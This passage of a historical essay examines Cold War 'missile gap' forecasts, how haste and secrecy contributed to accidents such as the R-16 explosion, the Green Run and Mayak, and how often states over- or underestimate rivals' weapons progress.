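By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that they described three possible Soviet programmes and let each agency choose among them. The result, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, gives the totals for mid-1963. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give what each agency had expected for mid-1961.

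| Date of estimate | Main forecast of Soviet ICBMs | Air Force view | Army and Navy view |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | 500 by the end of 1962, or 1961 with a crash programme | Agreed | No dispute over the number |
| December 1957 | 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | No separate figure | Army disagreed about range |
| February 1960 | 140–200 in mid-1961; 350–450 in mid-1963 | 185; 640 | About 140 in mid-1961 |
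| August 1960 | 150 in mid-1961; 400 in mid-1963 (CIA) | 200; 700 | 50; 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961; 150–300 in mid-1963 | At least 120; 550 | "A few"; 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at once; 75–125 in mid-1963 | About 50; about 250 | No dissent |
| **Actual launchers** | **4 in mid-1961; 91 in mid-1963** | | |

The forecasts from 1960 onwards are for launchers. The actual figures come from a CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint. Parkinson and Potter used later analysis of the whole Soviet programme. Even the Army and Navy, which made the lowest forecasts in 1960, expected more than ten times as many launchers for mid-1961 as the Soviet Union actually had.

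Historians disagree about which 1961 estimate corrected the error. *Are you really in a race?* credits the June estimate, following Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation. The documents point to the September estimate. Measured by the midpoint of each range, the June estimate halved the CIA's previous figure, from 150 launchers to 75, and the September estimate cut the June figure by about three-quarters.

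June's cut was slightly larger in absolute terms than September's, but the fear remained because a Soviet force of 50 to 100 launchers could still have matched or outnumbered the planned Atlas force. In the June estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), analysts thought that about 100 launchers would give Moscow a moderate assurance of severely damaging SAC's air bases. With 10 to 25 launchers, it would have had no such assurance. The September estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), reported a "sharp downward revision" and called the Soviet force only a limited threat to America's nuclear forces.

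The Army and Navy's dissent in the June document gave the right answer for 1961. The two services argued that the Soviet missile was so large and awkward that American intelligence would have noticed any substantial effort to build launch sites for it. The main estimate rested partly on what its drafters called their "sense of the tempo of the program", and they had not positively identified any launch sites outside the test range.

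### Why the error lasted

The analysts had little direct evidence, so they calculated how many missiles one or two Soviet factories could produce and how many an attacker would need to destroy SAC's bases. They treated the second figure as a guide to Soviet plans because they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to strike first and would pay for the missiles to do it. Kaplan says that hardly anyone in American intelligence questioned this assumption at the time.

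When US analysts did try to separate capacity from intention, politicians suspected a trick. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now looked at what the Soviet Union intended to do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why they had changed their standard. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, still wanted the estimate to include the largest force the Soviet Union could possibly have, which he put at 200 launchers. He argued that policymakers needed this figure for decisions about national security. McNamara later defended the same worst-case reasoning in public.

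Analysts also found ways to explain away the low number of Soviet tests. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the company that made the Atlas, knew from experience that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for service. He told the CIA that it must be missing most of the tests, rather than concluding that the Soviet missile was far from ready. An official committee looked for the missing tests, found none, and suspected that his Air Force sources had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

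In August 1959 a panel of outside experts under the missile engineer Laurence Hyland concluded that the Soviet missile programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort. The panel had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests by then and found 25. But it still thought that the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

Intelligence analysts should have given more weight to the absence of launch sites. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, as well as many factories. Analysts examined about 95 suspected locations and by September 1960 had confirmed only the known test range. The Air Force replied that the United States was failing to detect the evidence, and some SAC intelligence officers claimed that the missiles were hidden in barns and medieval monasteries.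 In its review, the CIA concedes that its analysts did not treat the lack of evidence for Soviet deployment as a sign that none had occurred.

The CIA also had few analysts working on such an important question. In early 1960 Inlow estimated that the directorate's work on ICBM deployment occupied the equivalent of 10 to 12 full-time analysts. The agency set up a task force of about 30 only after a hostile Senate hearing. Inlow doubted that extra analysts would make much difference without better information.

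Khrushchev deliberately added to the confusion. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and that June a CIA paper treated this as fact. Prados told the JFK Library audience that Khrushchev also had a spy, an American army officer named William Whalen, who could read the National Intelligence Estimates. Khrushchev could therefore learn what the Americans believed and adjust his bluff to match.

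Khrushchev's actual missile plans were much more modest than his claims. Soviet engineers had designed their first ICBM around a heavy early warhead, and the missile was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas. It needed its own railway line, and crews could not keep it fuelled for long. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these missiles and wait for a better one. Soviet records opened since then support the view that the government was short of money. The historian Timothy Naftali found its leaders debating how many floors to put on apartment blocks. In his reading, Khrushchev bluffed because he knew he was behind and feared that the United States would take advantage.

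At first, the Americans had no good way to check Khrushchev's missile claims. From 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed the missile test ranges, but they covered only some of the areas where missiles might be deployed. Eisenhower, worried about Soviet protests, stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. On 1 May 1960, after the flights had resumed, Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers's plane. His targets had included Plesetsk, the site of the first Soviet ICBM base. Eisenhower then ended the flights over the Soviet Union.

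Satellites solved the problem within about a year of their first success. Eisenhower had approved Corona, the first spy satellite programme, in February 1958. It succeeded only on its fourteenth attempt, in August 1960, but that mission brought back more usable film of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The early pictures were blurred, and analysts needed months to learn what a launch site looked like. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the CIA and the British, reported in the spring of 1961 that the gap was a hoax. By September the satellites had covered more than half of the most likely deployment areas, and the pictures, together with information from the test range, persuaded every agency except the Air Force that the gap did not exist.

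British analysts forecast Soviet ICBMs better than American analysts did, even before satellite evidence was available. Their raw intelligence was very similar, perhaps identical, but they made different assumptions about Soviet plans. They judged shorter-range Soviet missiles rather poorly for most of the period. Still, the comparison shows that the American forecasts were too high partly because of how analysts interpreted the evidence, not just because they lacked it.

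### What Eisenhower kept secret

Eisenhower doubted the missile gap more readily than most. When claims of a gap began to spread in 1958, he asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the earlier bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the bomber forecasts had depended on a second factory that the Soviet Union never built. Eisenhower decided he could resist the new alarm as well.

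Eisenhower could not show the public why he was calm about Soviet missiles. In August 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former secretary of the Air Force, gave him a letter saying that his intelligence officials were misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's informants could not know everything that senior officials knew. He was referring to the U-2 spy plane and a radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet missile tests, but he didn't tell Symington about either. Nobody in Congress knew that the U-2 existed, so Eisenhower seemed complacent.

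Secrecy also misled people whose work was to question such numbers. RAND, which studied nuclear strategy for the Air Force, stopped receiving the NIEs after 1958, just before the forecasts began to fall. From then on it saw mainly Air Force figures. RAND analysts tried to allow for error by testing their conclusions against a Soviet force of only 150 or 250 missiles. They thought this was cautious, not knowing that the Army and Navy expected 50.

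### Election politics or honest belief?

John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate and 1960 presidential campaigns, blaming "penny-pinching budget cutbacks" for a Soviet lead. Symington also wanted to be president, and his main source was Lanphier, whose company stood to sell more missiles if Congress believed in the gap. The Air Force leaked its own high forecasts to friendly journalists. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, and the Air Force would get most of the money.

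Press reports made matters worse. Prados recalls that in early 1960 Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, refused to give senators the contents of the latest estimate. Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12, roughly the numbers of Soviet and American missiles in question. Dulles did so, and the next day's *New York Times* reported that he had conceded a three-to-one Soviet advantage.

But politics cannot explain why the secret forecasts were too high, because officials wrote them for one another and did not expect voters to read them. The State Department, which bought no missiles, sided with the higher figures in 1960 and went above the CIA's range in June 1961. Even the CIA analysts who had shown that there was no bomber gap still believed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy America's nuclear forces. Kaplan thinks that Kennedy believed in the missile gap too.

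Kennedy's officials treated the missile gap as a mistake rather than a lie. On a secret White House recording, McNamara calls it a "myth" and blames emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon. Kennedy then jokes that he was one of those who spread it. The CIA review says that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blames the Soviet surge in rocketry and the public habit of comparing possible Soviet forces with planned American ones. That conclusion is convenient for the agency, because its own forecasts supplied the Soviet figures in that comparison.

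The missile gap most likely arose because politicians and the Air Force exaggerated a fear that was already sincere. This is threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports, knowingly or not. Sincere belief made the exaggeration more effective because Eisenhower's critics could quote genuine estimates.

### What the fear sped up

Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up funding for about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. The main missiles under development were Atlas, Titan, Minuteman and Polaris. Atlas and Titan were large liquid-fuelled ICBMs. Minuteman used solid fuel and could stand ready in an underground silo. Submarines could fire Polaris from under water, and each submarine carried sixteen.

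The United States already planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 when the first alarming NIE appeared in November 1957, so fear of a gap does not explain why it was building ICBMs. The first American ICBM unit entered service in 1959. *Are you really in a race?* estimates a speed-up of around five years, but that figure covers the whole period of alarm about Soviet weapons, which began before Sputnik.

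The people building the missiles felt hurried. Gene Poteat, who tested missile guidance systems at Cape Canaveral in the 1950s and later joined the CIA, remembered thinking that he was in a "deadly race" and that the Soviet Union was ahead. American rockets were blowing up on the launch pad at the time. He and his colleagues had no intelligence of their own and heard about the danger from the Air Force, which was paying for their work.

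The Air Force also spread its bombers over more bases and began keeping some of them in the air, which made them harder to destroy on the ground. The constant flying later led to serious accidents. Kaplan points out that these steps had other benefits for the Air Force, since constant flying wore out aircraft and strengthened the case for new ones. The Air Force resisted the Gaither committee's proposal to put bombers in hardened shelters, which might have cost $10 billion without adding any bombers. Fear of a Soviet attack therefore sped up the measures that the Air Force already had reasons to like.

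Kennedy sped up some of the programmes further as soon as he took office. In his State of the Union address on 30 January 1961, he promised to put more Polaris submarines on station at least nine months earlier than planned. In March he asked Congress for ten more of the submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast. According to Kaplan, the people in power understood by about that month that the missile gap did not exist.

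### A thousand Minutemen

The United States went on to build 1,000 Minutemen after learning it was ahead, while the Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers of all types in mid-1963. This suggests that fear of a Soviet lead was not setting the pace. The news came early enough to affect the plans. The Office of the Historian's *September 1961* lists a memorandum by General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, with recommendations on nuclear forces for 1963 to 1967, which he sent three days before the September estimate.

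According to Naftali, Kennedy asked McNamara why they had to buy so many missiles when the Soviet Union had fewer than they had thought. The reason was political, since nobody wanted to risk Moscow starting a huge programme the next day and overtaking the United States four years later. The fear had shifted from the missiles the Soviet Union supposedly had to those it might build.

The September estimate gave this fear some support. Its drafters still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable, and thought the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. Two years at those rates would have brought the total from the 75 to 125 forecast for mid-1963 to between 275 and 425 by mid-1965. That made a case for continuing to build, but even 425 launchers was less than half of the eventual Minuteman force.

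Another argument for Minuteman did not depend on the gap. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, argued in an influential article in January 1959 that the United States should judge its strength by how many of its weapons would survive a surprise attack, not by how many missiles each side had. Minutemen in hardened silos and Polaris missiles at sea would survive much better than bombers on open airfields. This was a reason to replace vulnerable weapons, but it did not require a thousand new ones. According to the June 1961 estimate, the Soviet Union would need several thousand launchers to threaten all the hardened missile sites that the United States was planning. With fewer than a hundred launchers, it could not have destroyed even a much smaller force.

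Military pressure also pushed the number up. Gresham, in a popular history, attributes a figure of 10,000 Minutemen to General Thomas Power, the head of SAC. Compared with that, 1,000 was a compromise, and the better intelligence may have helped civilian officials hold it there. But the build-up still did not slow after good news about the rival, just as the Manhattan Project had not in the winter of 1944–45. The Manhattan Project continued because there was a war to finish, while the 1961 programmes continued mainly because the military wanted them and politicians feared being blamed if the Soviet Union caught up.

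The correction did affect other parts of defence policy. Naftali finds that by early 1962 the Kennedy administration worried less about a Soviet surprise attack and more about Soviet influence in poorer countries. It put more effort into conventional forces and fighting guerrillas, but it did not cut the missile programme to match its new view of the threat.

Khrushchev had exaggerated Soviet strength to keep the Americans from exploiting his weakness, but his bluff encouraged them to build a much larger lead. Kaplan says the American build-up may have spurred the Soviet Union to match it, though others think Moscow would have expanded its forces anyway. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* records that American analysts underestimated the Soviet expansion when it came.

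## What did the haste cost in safety?

Hurried weapons projects injured and killed people in the early Cold War, but fear of a rival explains less of this harm than one might expect. The fear was responsible only if it hurried the project and the hurry removed a check that would have prevented the harm. None of four cases between 1948 and 1960 has strong evidence for both links.

### The R-16 explosion

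In the autumn of 1960, the Soviet Union was behind the United States in ICBMs, and the Americans also had shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. The Soviet ICBM, the R-7A, took more than 20 hours to prepare for launch. According to Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, Soviet leaders therefore wanted an ICBM that could be launched faster, and they wanted it as soon as possible. Mikhail Yangel's design bureau was developing this missile, the R-16.

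The American threat explains why Moscow wanted the R-16 missile, but not why its first launch was moved up. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) cites the Soviet rocket designer Boris Chertok, who wrote that work on the missile was ahead of schedule, with a first launch planned for July 1961. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, then decided to launch about eight months earlier, by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

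Yangel sent the first rocket to the Baikonur test range in September with many technical problems unsolved, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. Crews fuelled it on 23 October. Everyone they didn't need should have left the launch pad by then, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 others stayed. General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the range, could not enforce the rule on Nedelin, his superior. The rocket was leaking more than 140 drops of fuel a minute, which the managers called acceptable.

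That day an electrical fault burst the seals that kept fuel out of the lines to the first-stage engines. The rocket could now stay fuelled for two days at most. Gerchik later said that his team proposed draining it and removing it from the pad, and that the managers refused. In some accounts Nedelin shouted that a nuclear war would leave no chance for such things. But the crews had no procedure for draining the rocket, and the corrosive fuel would have made it useless for another attempt.

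The managers stopped work overnight to replace faulty parts and tried again on 24 October. Nedelin took at least two calls from the Kremlin asking when the rocket would fly, then had himself driven to the pad, where he sat within 20 metres of the rocket. The crews were running several tests at once to save time. About half an hour before the planned launch, someone in the command bunker moved a switch back to its starting position, which fired the second-stage engine into the fuel tank below.

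About 250 people were near the rocket. The official death toll eventually reached 92, including Nedelin, though Russian sources disagree about the number. Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette with two colleagues who hoped to talk him into another delay.

The official investigators blamed a flaw in the control system, which no earlier test had revealed, and managers who were too confident that the missile was safe. A slower schedule might not have prevented the fire, but clearing the pad would have prevented most of the deaths. The evidence that the hurry did harm is therefore strong. The evidence that rivalry with the United States caused the hurry is much weaker, because an ambitious marshal wanted the launch as a present for Khrushchev, timed for a holiday.

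The investigators recommended more tests and better safety measures. They also wanted the launch pad repaired within 10 to 15 days so that tests could resume in November.

### The Polaris warhead

Three weeks after the explosion, the American submarine *George Washington* went to sea armed with Polaris missiles. The United States had plainly hurried the program out of fear of the Soviet Union. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, the original plan was for a first missile in 1963 and full capability by 1965. After Sputnik, officials asked Livermore, which was designing the warhead, whether it could deliver several years earlier. The defence secretary then requested the first warheads by October 1960. The laboratory describes the result as five years ahead of schedule, but it was closer to three years ahead of the date planned for the first missile.

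The designers wanted a warhead that could not produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive went off by accident. They had not achieved this when the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1958, under a moratorium that lasted until 1961. Without tests they could not prove a safer design, so they added a mechanical safety device to the existing one. Such devices were not new, and the designers were fully confident in this one.

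Corrosion later jammed the safety device in Polaris warheads. In many of the warheads that inspectors sampled, the device would not have released completely, so a large fraction of the Polaris warheads would have failed to explode in a war. That fraction was growing as the warheads aged. Livermore eventually replaced the device with a safer design, which needed a nuclear test.

The fault hurt nobody, because it made the warheads harder to set off. But it left a force that had been hurried to sea to deter the Soviet Union much weaker than its commanders believed.

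It is also unclear whether a slower schedule would have prevented the fault. The moratorium stopped the tests regardless of the Navy's schedule. If the Navy had kept to 1963, Livermore would have had more than a year of renewed testing before the first missile entered service, but nobody in 1958 knew when testing would resume. Other American warheads had similar trouble. Half of the ten new designs that entered service between 1961 and 1964 developed problems that only further tests could resolve. Livermore later used this history to argue against a test ban, so it had a reason to emphasise the moratorium over the schedule. Even so, the schedule probably contributed only by making it harder to wait.

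The laboratory's doubts had been about feasibility. In 1956, more than a year before Sputnik, the physicist Edward Teller promised a small, powerful warhead within five years. His colleague Harold Brown was not very optimistic, but he and most of the laboratory decided to go ahead.

### The Green Run

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. According to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*, U.S. officials feared a Soviet nuclear arsenal and needed a way to monitor its production. Plants that make plutonium give off radioactive gases, which the Air Force hoped to detect. It had already tried this at Hanford, the wartime plutonium plant, but its aircraft could not detect the gases more than two miles away because Hanford had become good at cleaning its exhaust.

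On 25 October 1949, representatives of the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, which ran Hanford, agreed to make Hanford's exhaust more radioactive. The fullest account comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a government body that investigated such releases in the 1990s.

The main danger was iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that collects in the thyroid gland. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so Hanford usually let used reactor fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it to extract the plutonium. The Green Run fuel cooled for only 16 days. It missed nine or ten halvings, so it held roughly 600 to 1,400 times as much iodine-131 as usual. The operators also left the scrubbers off, which normally removed about 90 per cent of the iodine from the exhaust.

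Jack Healy, a Hanford radiation safety scientist, approved the release on the evening of 2 December, although the weather did not meet the plan's requirements. The radioactive cloud hung over the area for several days. It is uncertain whether anyone objected beforehand. Gizmodo quotes another Hanford scientist saying that the staff knew about the weather and "didn't want the release to be done then". Some people have suspected that the Air Force insisted on going ahead, but Healy recalled no such pressure.

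ACHRE puts the release at roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131 (a curie is a unit of radioactivity). Gizmodo gives a range of 7,000 to 12,000 and says this was two or three times the planned amount. Radioactivity on nearby plants reached 400 times the level then considered safe for livestock over the long term, and in animals' thyroids it reached about 80 times the corresponding limit.

ACHRE judged the effects on public health to be quite limited, but this was partly luck. Nobody yet understood that the iodine reached people mainly through milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass, or that children were most at risk. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, wrote that month that the danger to staff had been negligible, but that his safety divisions would resist doing it again.

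Fear of Soviet progress clearly caused the Green Run release, but it was hardly a case of haste in the ordinary sense. The planners shortened the cooling time to get a stronger signal, not to finish sooner, giving up a safety margin to find out how far the Soviets had got. At most, the decision to go ahead in poor weather may have reflected impatience.

The Green Run yielded little information. Aircraft detected the gases more than 100 miles away, but so much contamination settled on the instruments that it was hard to measure anything else. The Air Force's secret histories of its atomic intelligence work never mention the Green Run. In 1952, the AEC based its description of how to detect a plutonium plant on routine surveys of Hanford's ordinary pollution.

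Hanford's wartime releases had more to do with haste than the Green Run did. The plant released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1947, about eighty times as much as in the Green Run, and ACHRE links this to the rush to produce plutonium. But the heaviest releases came from 1945 onwards, when the project's leaders already knew that Germany had no bomb.

### Mayak

The Soviet counterpart to Hanford, Mayak, began operating in the southern Urals in 1948 and did far more damage than the other three cases. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* reports that until 1953, Mayak workers received an average of about 200 milligrays (a unit of absorbed radiation energy) or more a year from external radiation. In recent decades the average has not exceeded 5 milligrays a year. Some workers accumulated as much as 10,000 milligrays over their careers. Many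 also breathed in plutonium dust, most heavily between 1949 and 1958, when the plant had no respirators for them.

*Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* covers 22,377 workers, 43 of whom had suffered acute radiation sickness, the illness caused by a very large dose of radiation in a short time.

Mayak also dumped radioactive waste into the Techa river. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* puts the total at 76 million cubic metres, containing 2.75 million curies. People in the villages downstream drank the river water and cooked with it, and the study draws on a group of more than 18,000 of them.

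The American threat could well have been behind the pollution of the river. The United States had owned atomic bombs since 1945, and the Soviet Union was trying to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, but *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* puts about 98 per cent of the radioactive release into the river between December 1949 and November 1951. These dates don't fit the simple explanation that managers polluted the river to get the first bomb. The worst of the pollution might still have come from a rush to build an arsenal, but that would need separate evidence.

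The medical literature gives other reasons. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* cites inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials, while *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* adds faulty processes and poor protective equipment. Both study radiation doses and their effects, so they cannot settle why managers accepted the doses or whether anyone at the Mayak plant protested. Mayak is therefore good evidence of the harm a dangerous weapons programme can do to people, but it does little to show that fear of a rival made the programme dangerous.

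### What else could explain the harm?

Inexperience played a part at both plutonium plants, as the ignorance about milk shows, but it cannot fully explain what happened at Mayak. Workers there received much larger doses than workers at Hanford, which had opened several years earlier, so it was possible to make plutonium in the 1940s without exposing people so heavily. We cannot tell from the difference in doses whether Soviet managers did not know how to protect workers or thought protection took too long.

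Low safety standards were part of the problem, but people sometimes broke even those. The Green Run departed from Hanford's 1949 safety practices, and ACHRE says it would not have met those of the wartime rush either. The range's rules prohibited the crowd around the R-16.

Secrecy did damage that had little to do with speed. During the war Du Pont, then Hanford's contractor, proposed a practice evacuation, and General Groves refused because it would reveal too much. In 1946 a Hanford biologist toured nearby farms under a false name, pretending to be from the Department of Agriculture, to secretly measure radiation from the animals' thyroids. At Baikonur, guards kept out an engineer who was carrying a diagram of the rocket's complicated electrical system. After the explosion, officials at first refused to tell the hospital which chemical had poisoned its patients.

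States keep weapons work secret mainly because they have rivals, so secrecy is another way rivalry can cause harm, even in a project that isn't rushed.

Fear of a superior also played a large part in the R-16 disaster. Officers who would not give orders to a marshal about a missile would probably not have given them about a peaceful rocket either. A leader can demand results by an anniversary without any foreign threat, though Nedelin's reported remark about nuclear war suggests the threat made objections easier to dismiss.

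### Hurried projects that kept their safety work

Some programmes were both fast and careful. In 1947 advisers to the AEC, which had just taken over the American nuclear plants, concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". Hanford began cooling its fuel for longer and, in 1948, started using scrubbers or filters. By 1949 its daily iodine emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak, even though, according to the National Park Service, plutonium production rose dramatically as the Cold War began.

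At a more dangerous moment, during the missile-gap years, the American military accepted a delay for a safety problem that it knew about and had a remedy for. During the test moratorium, weapons scientists noticed that a new hydrogen bomb, the B28, might produce a nuclear explosion in an accident. Production slowed drastically, and Strategic Air Command put missions in Europe on hold at a time of high international tension. The scientists could switch to a safer design because they had data from an earlier test.

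Even Mayak took some safety precautions. *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers* records that, from the beginning, workers wore film badges to measure gamma radiation. But for more than a decade, until the 1960s, the plant did not monitor the plutonium inside their bodies.

### From a deadline to a skipped check

A fixed date harms safety most when leaders choose it before engineers know how long the checks will take. Once the date cannot move, any problem a check finds threatens the schedule. For Polaris, the defence secretary made his formal request after successful tests of the warhead design. Nedelin's date was set before the tests, and his crews had to fit them into whatever time was left.

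Early shortcuts make later ones more tempting. Once the crews had fuelled the R-16, they would have lost the rocket by stopping, and when the seals burst they had only two days left to launch it. A manager who would have chosen to postpone a week earlier might reasonably have chosen to go ahead by then, although the danger was greater.

People under pressure also accept substitutes for proper tests and repairs. Livermore fitted the Polaris warhead with a mechanical device in place of a design it could not test, and the R-16 managers assigned a chemical unit to contain the leak instead of repairing it. Each substitute dealt with the problem its makers could see, but the Polaris device later corroded and stopped working as intended.

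An objector needs enough authority to stop the work. Gerchik commanded the test range, but he would have had to overrule the person who had set the date. Lack of authority is a weaker explanation for the Green Run, because Healy belonged to the division responsible for radiation safety and made the decision himself. Parker objected firmly, but only after the release, so his objection could only prevent another one.

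Some of the faults came to light too late to act on. The Polaris mechanism failed only with age, and the R-16's control system had passed its earlier tests. Secrecy then delayed the lessons for people outside the projects. The Green Run remained classified until 1986. The families of the men who died at Baikonur were told to say the men had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet press did not report the explosion until 1989.

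## How often do states misjudge a rival's progress, and in which direction?

In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield argues that the atomic scientists of the 1940s and the RAND analysts of the 1950s made the same mistake of urging an all-out effort to beat a rival that was not making one. He thinks this mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. If the bomb had arrived only after Stalin's death in March 1953, the great powers might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it, and the Soviet Union would have had no American design to steal.

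Belfield and Christian Ruhl (2022) made a shorter version of this case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They use the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that poorly suits a country's situation. But they think the scientists were "surely right" to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. A reader complained that the essay focused on two examples that supported its argument and gave little attention to those that didn't. Belfield agreed that the essay could not show which mistake was more common, and said it was meant as a cautionary tale.

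More cases that support Belfield are easy to find. During the bomber gap of the mid-1950s, the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers, while the Soviet Union only ever produced 93 Bison bombers. States have also seriously underestimated their rivals.

### The first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. According to Houghton's *(W)Archives* article in War on the Rocks, American intelligence agencies had thought 1953 the most probable date, General Groves had predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman had thought the Soviet Union would "never" manage it.

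The agencies had also given an earliest possible date, the middle of 1950, which was less than a year after the actual test. They repeated both dates in a memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test. A planner who relied on the worst case would therefore have been nearly right about the Soviet Union, although the same habit had led to fears in 1942 of German bombs that did not exist.

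The forecasters thought poorly of Soviet industry, and they didn't know how much Soviet spies had taken from Los Alamos. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises another explanation from Houghton, that Groves had run the intelligence effort against Germany from one office, while nobody had comparable control of the effort against the Soviet Union. That may have mattered, but even a reorganised effort could not have sent investigators into the Soviet Union as the Alsos mission had been sent into Germany.

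### Soviet missiles after the gap

American analysts forecast far too many Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and later forecast too few. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, argued in 1974 that the United States had been underestimating Soviet missile deployment. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, uses Wohlstetter's work to argue that the United States did not lead an arms race. The United States had stopped increasing its number of ICBMs, partly in the hope that Moscow would stop too. According to Costlow and colleagues, officials expected the Soviet Union to be content with equality and were surprised when it kept building.

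The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* concedes that the agency's analysts failed to recognise what Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or pass the American force. They underestimated the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as much as they had overestimated it in the previous decade. Because the Soviet force was by then much larger, the later error was far smaller as a percentage. In round figures, a forecast of 150 launchers is many times too high if the rival has four, but a forecast of 850 is only 15 per cent too low if it has 1,000.

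A critic of Wohlstetter replied in The New York Review of Books that government experts had usually overestimated the danger, and that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded their worst case. Wohlstetter and the critic could both be right about some forecasts, since the true figure can fall between the main estimate and the worst case. But the CIA's account supports Wohlstetter on the number of ICBM launchers in the 1960s.

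The longest comparison, the economist Oliver Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, sets about 300 secret American estimates and forecasts of Soviet bombers, ICBMs and submarine missiles against figures that independent researchers compiled after the Cold War. For ICBM launchers, the estimates were too high under Eisenhower and too low under Johnson. They caught up with the actual numbers in Nixon's first years, then became much too high and mostly stayed too high until the Cold War ended. So the estimates were probably too high again by the time Wohlstetter complained about underestimates.

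Analysts could also misjudge the missiles' capabilities. In the 1970s many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles could destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. Pavel Podvig concludes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the United States seriously overestimated the Soviet force and that the window never existed.

### The hidden biological weapons programme

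The United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other over biological weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned them. But Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in fields such as genetics and assumed that they would cheat. According to *Are you really in a race?*, this was partly why the Soviet Union broke the convention and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

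Western governments did not grasp the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme for more than fifteen years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials had blamed contaminated meat.

Nixon's announcement was public and true, but it did not reassure Moscow. It is hard to say how far the false belief drove the Soviet programme. Soviet officials who wanted biological weapons had a strong motive to insist that the Americans were secretly making them, and Belfield notes that the programme had a powerful military and industrial lobby behind it. Nixon's decision had dissolved the equivalent lobby in the United States.

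### Counting the errors

States have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals, so a few researchers have tried to count how often each happens. Writing for Good Authority, Alex Bollfrass compared how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked other countries' nuclear programmes during the Cold War. Bollfrass calculates that the American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while the German ones were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, agencies have underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it, which makes the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 a famous exception. The article gives no sample size, so it is hard to know how reliable the ten-to-one ratio is.

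In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 per cent of the testable assessments were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to analysts learning from their early failures. The missile gap estimates were corrected in the same years. *Misunderestimation*, a 2006 conference paper, describes a more uneven record, in which the United States overestimated some countries' nuclear programmes and underestimated others'.

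Most of these judgements concerned countries trying to get a first bomb, and misjudging them did not usually mean losing a race. Latham's figures are closer to a case of two leading powers watching each other, and there the overestimates seem to have lasted longer. Applying Bollfrass's ratio to a contest between superpowers would therefore be a mistake.

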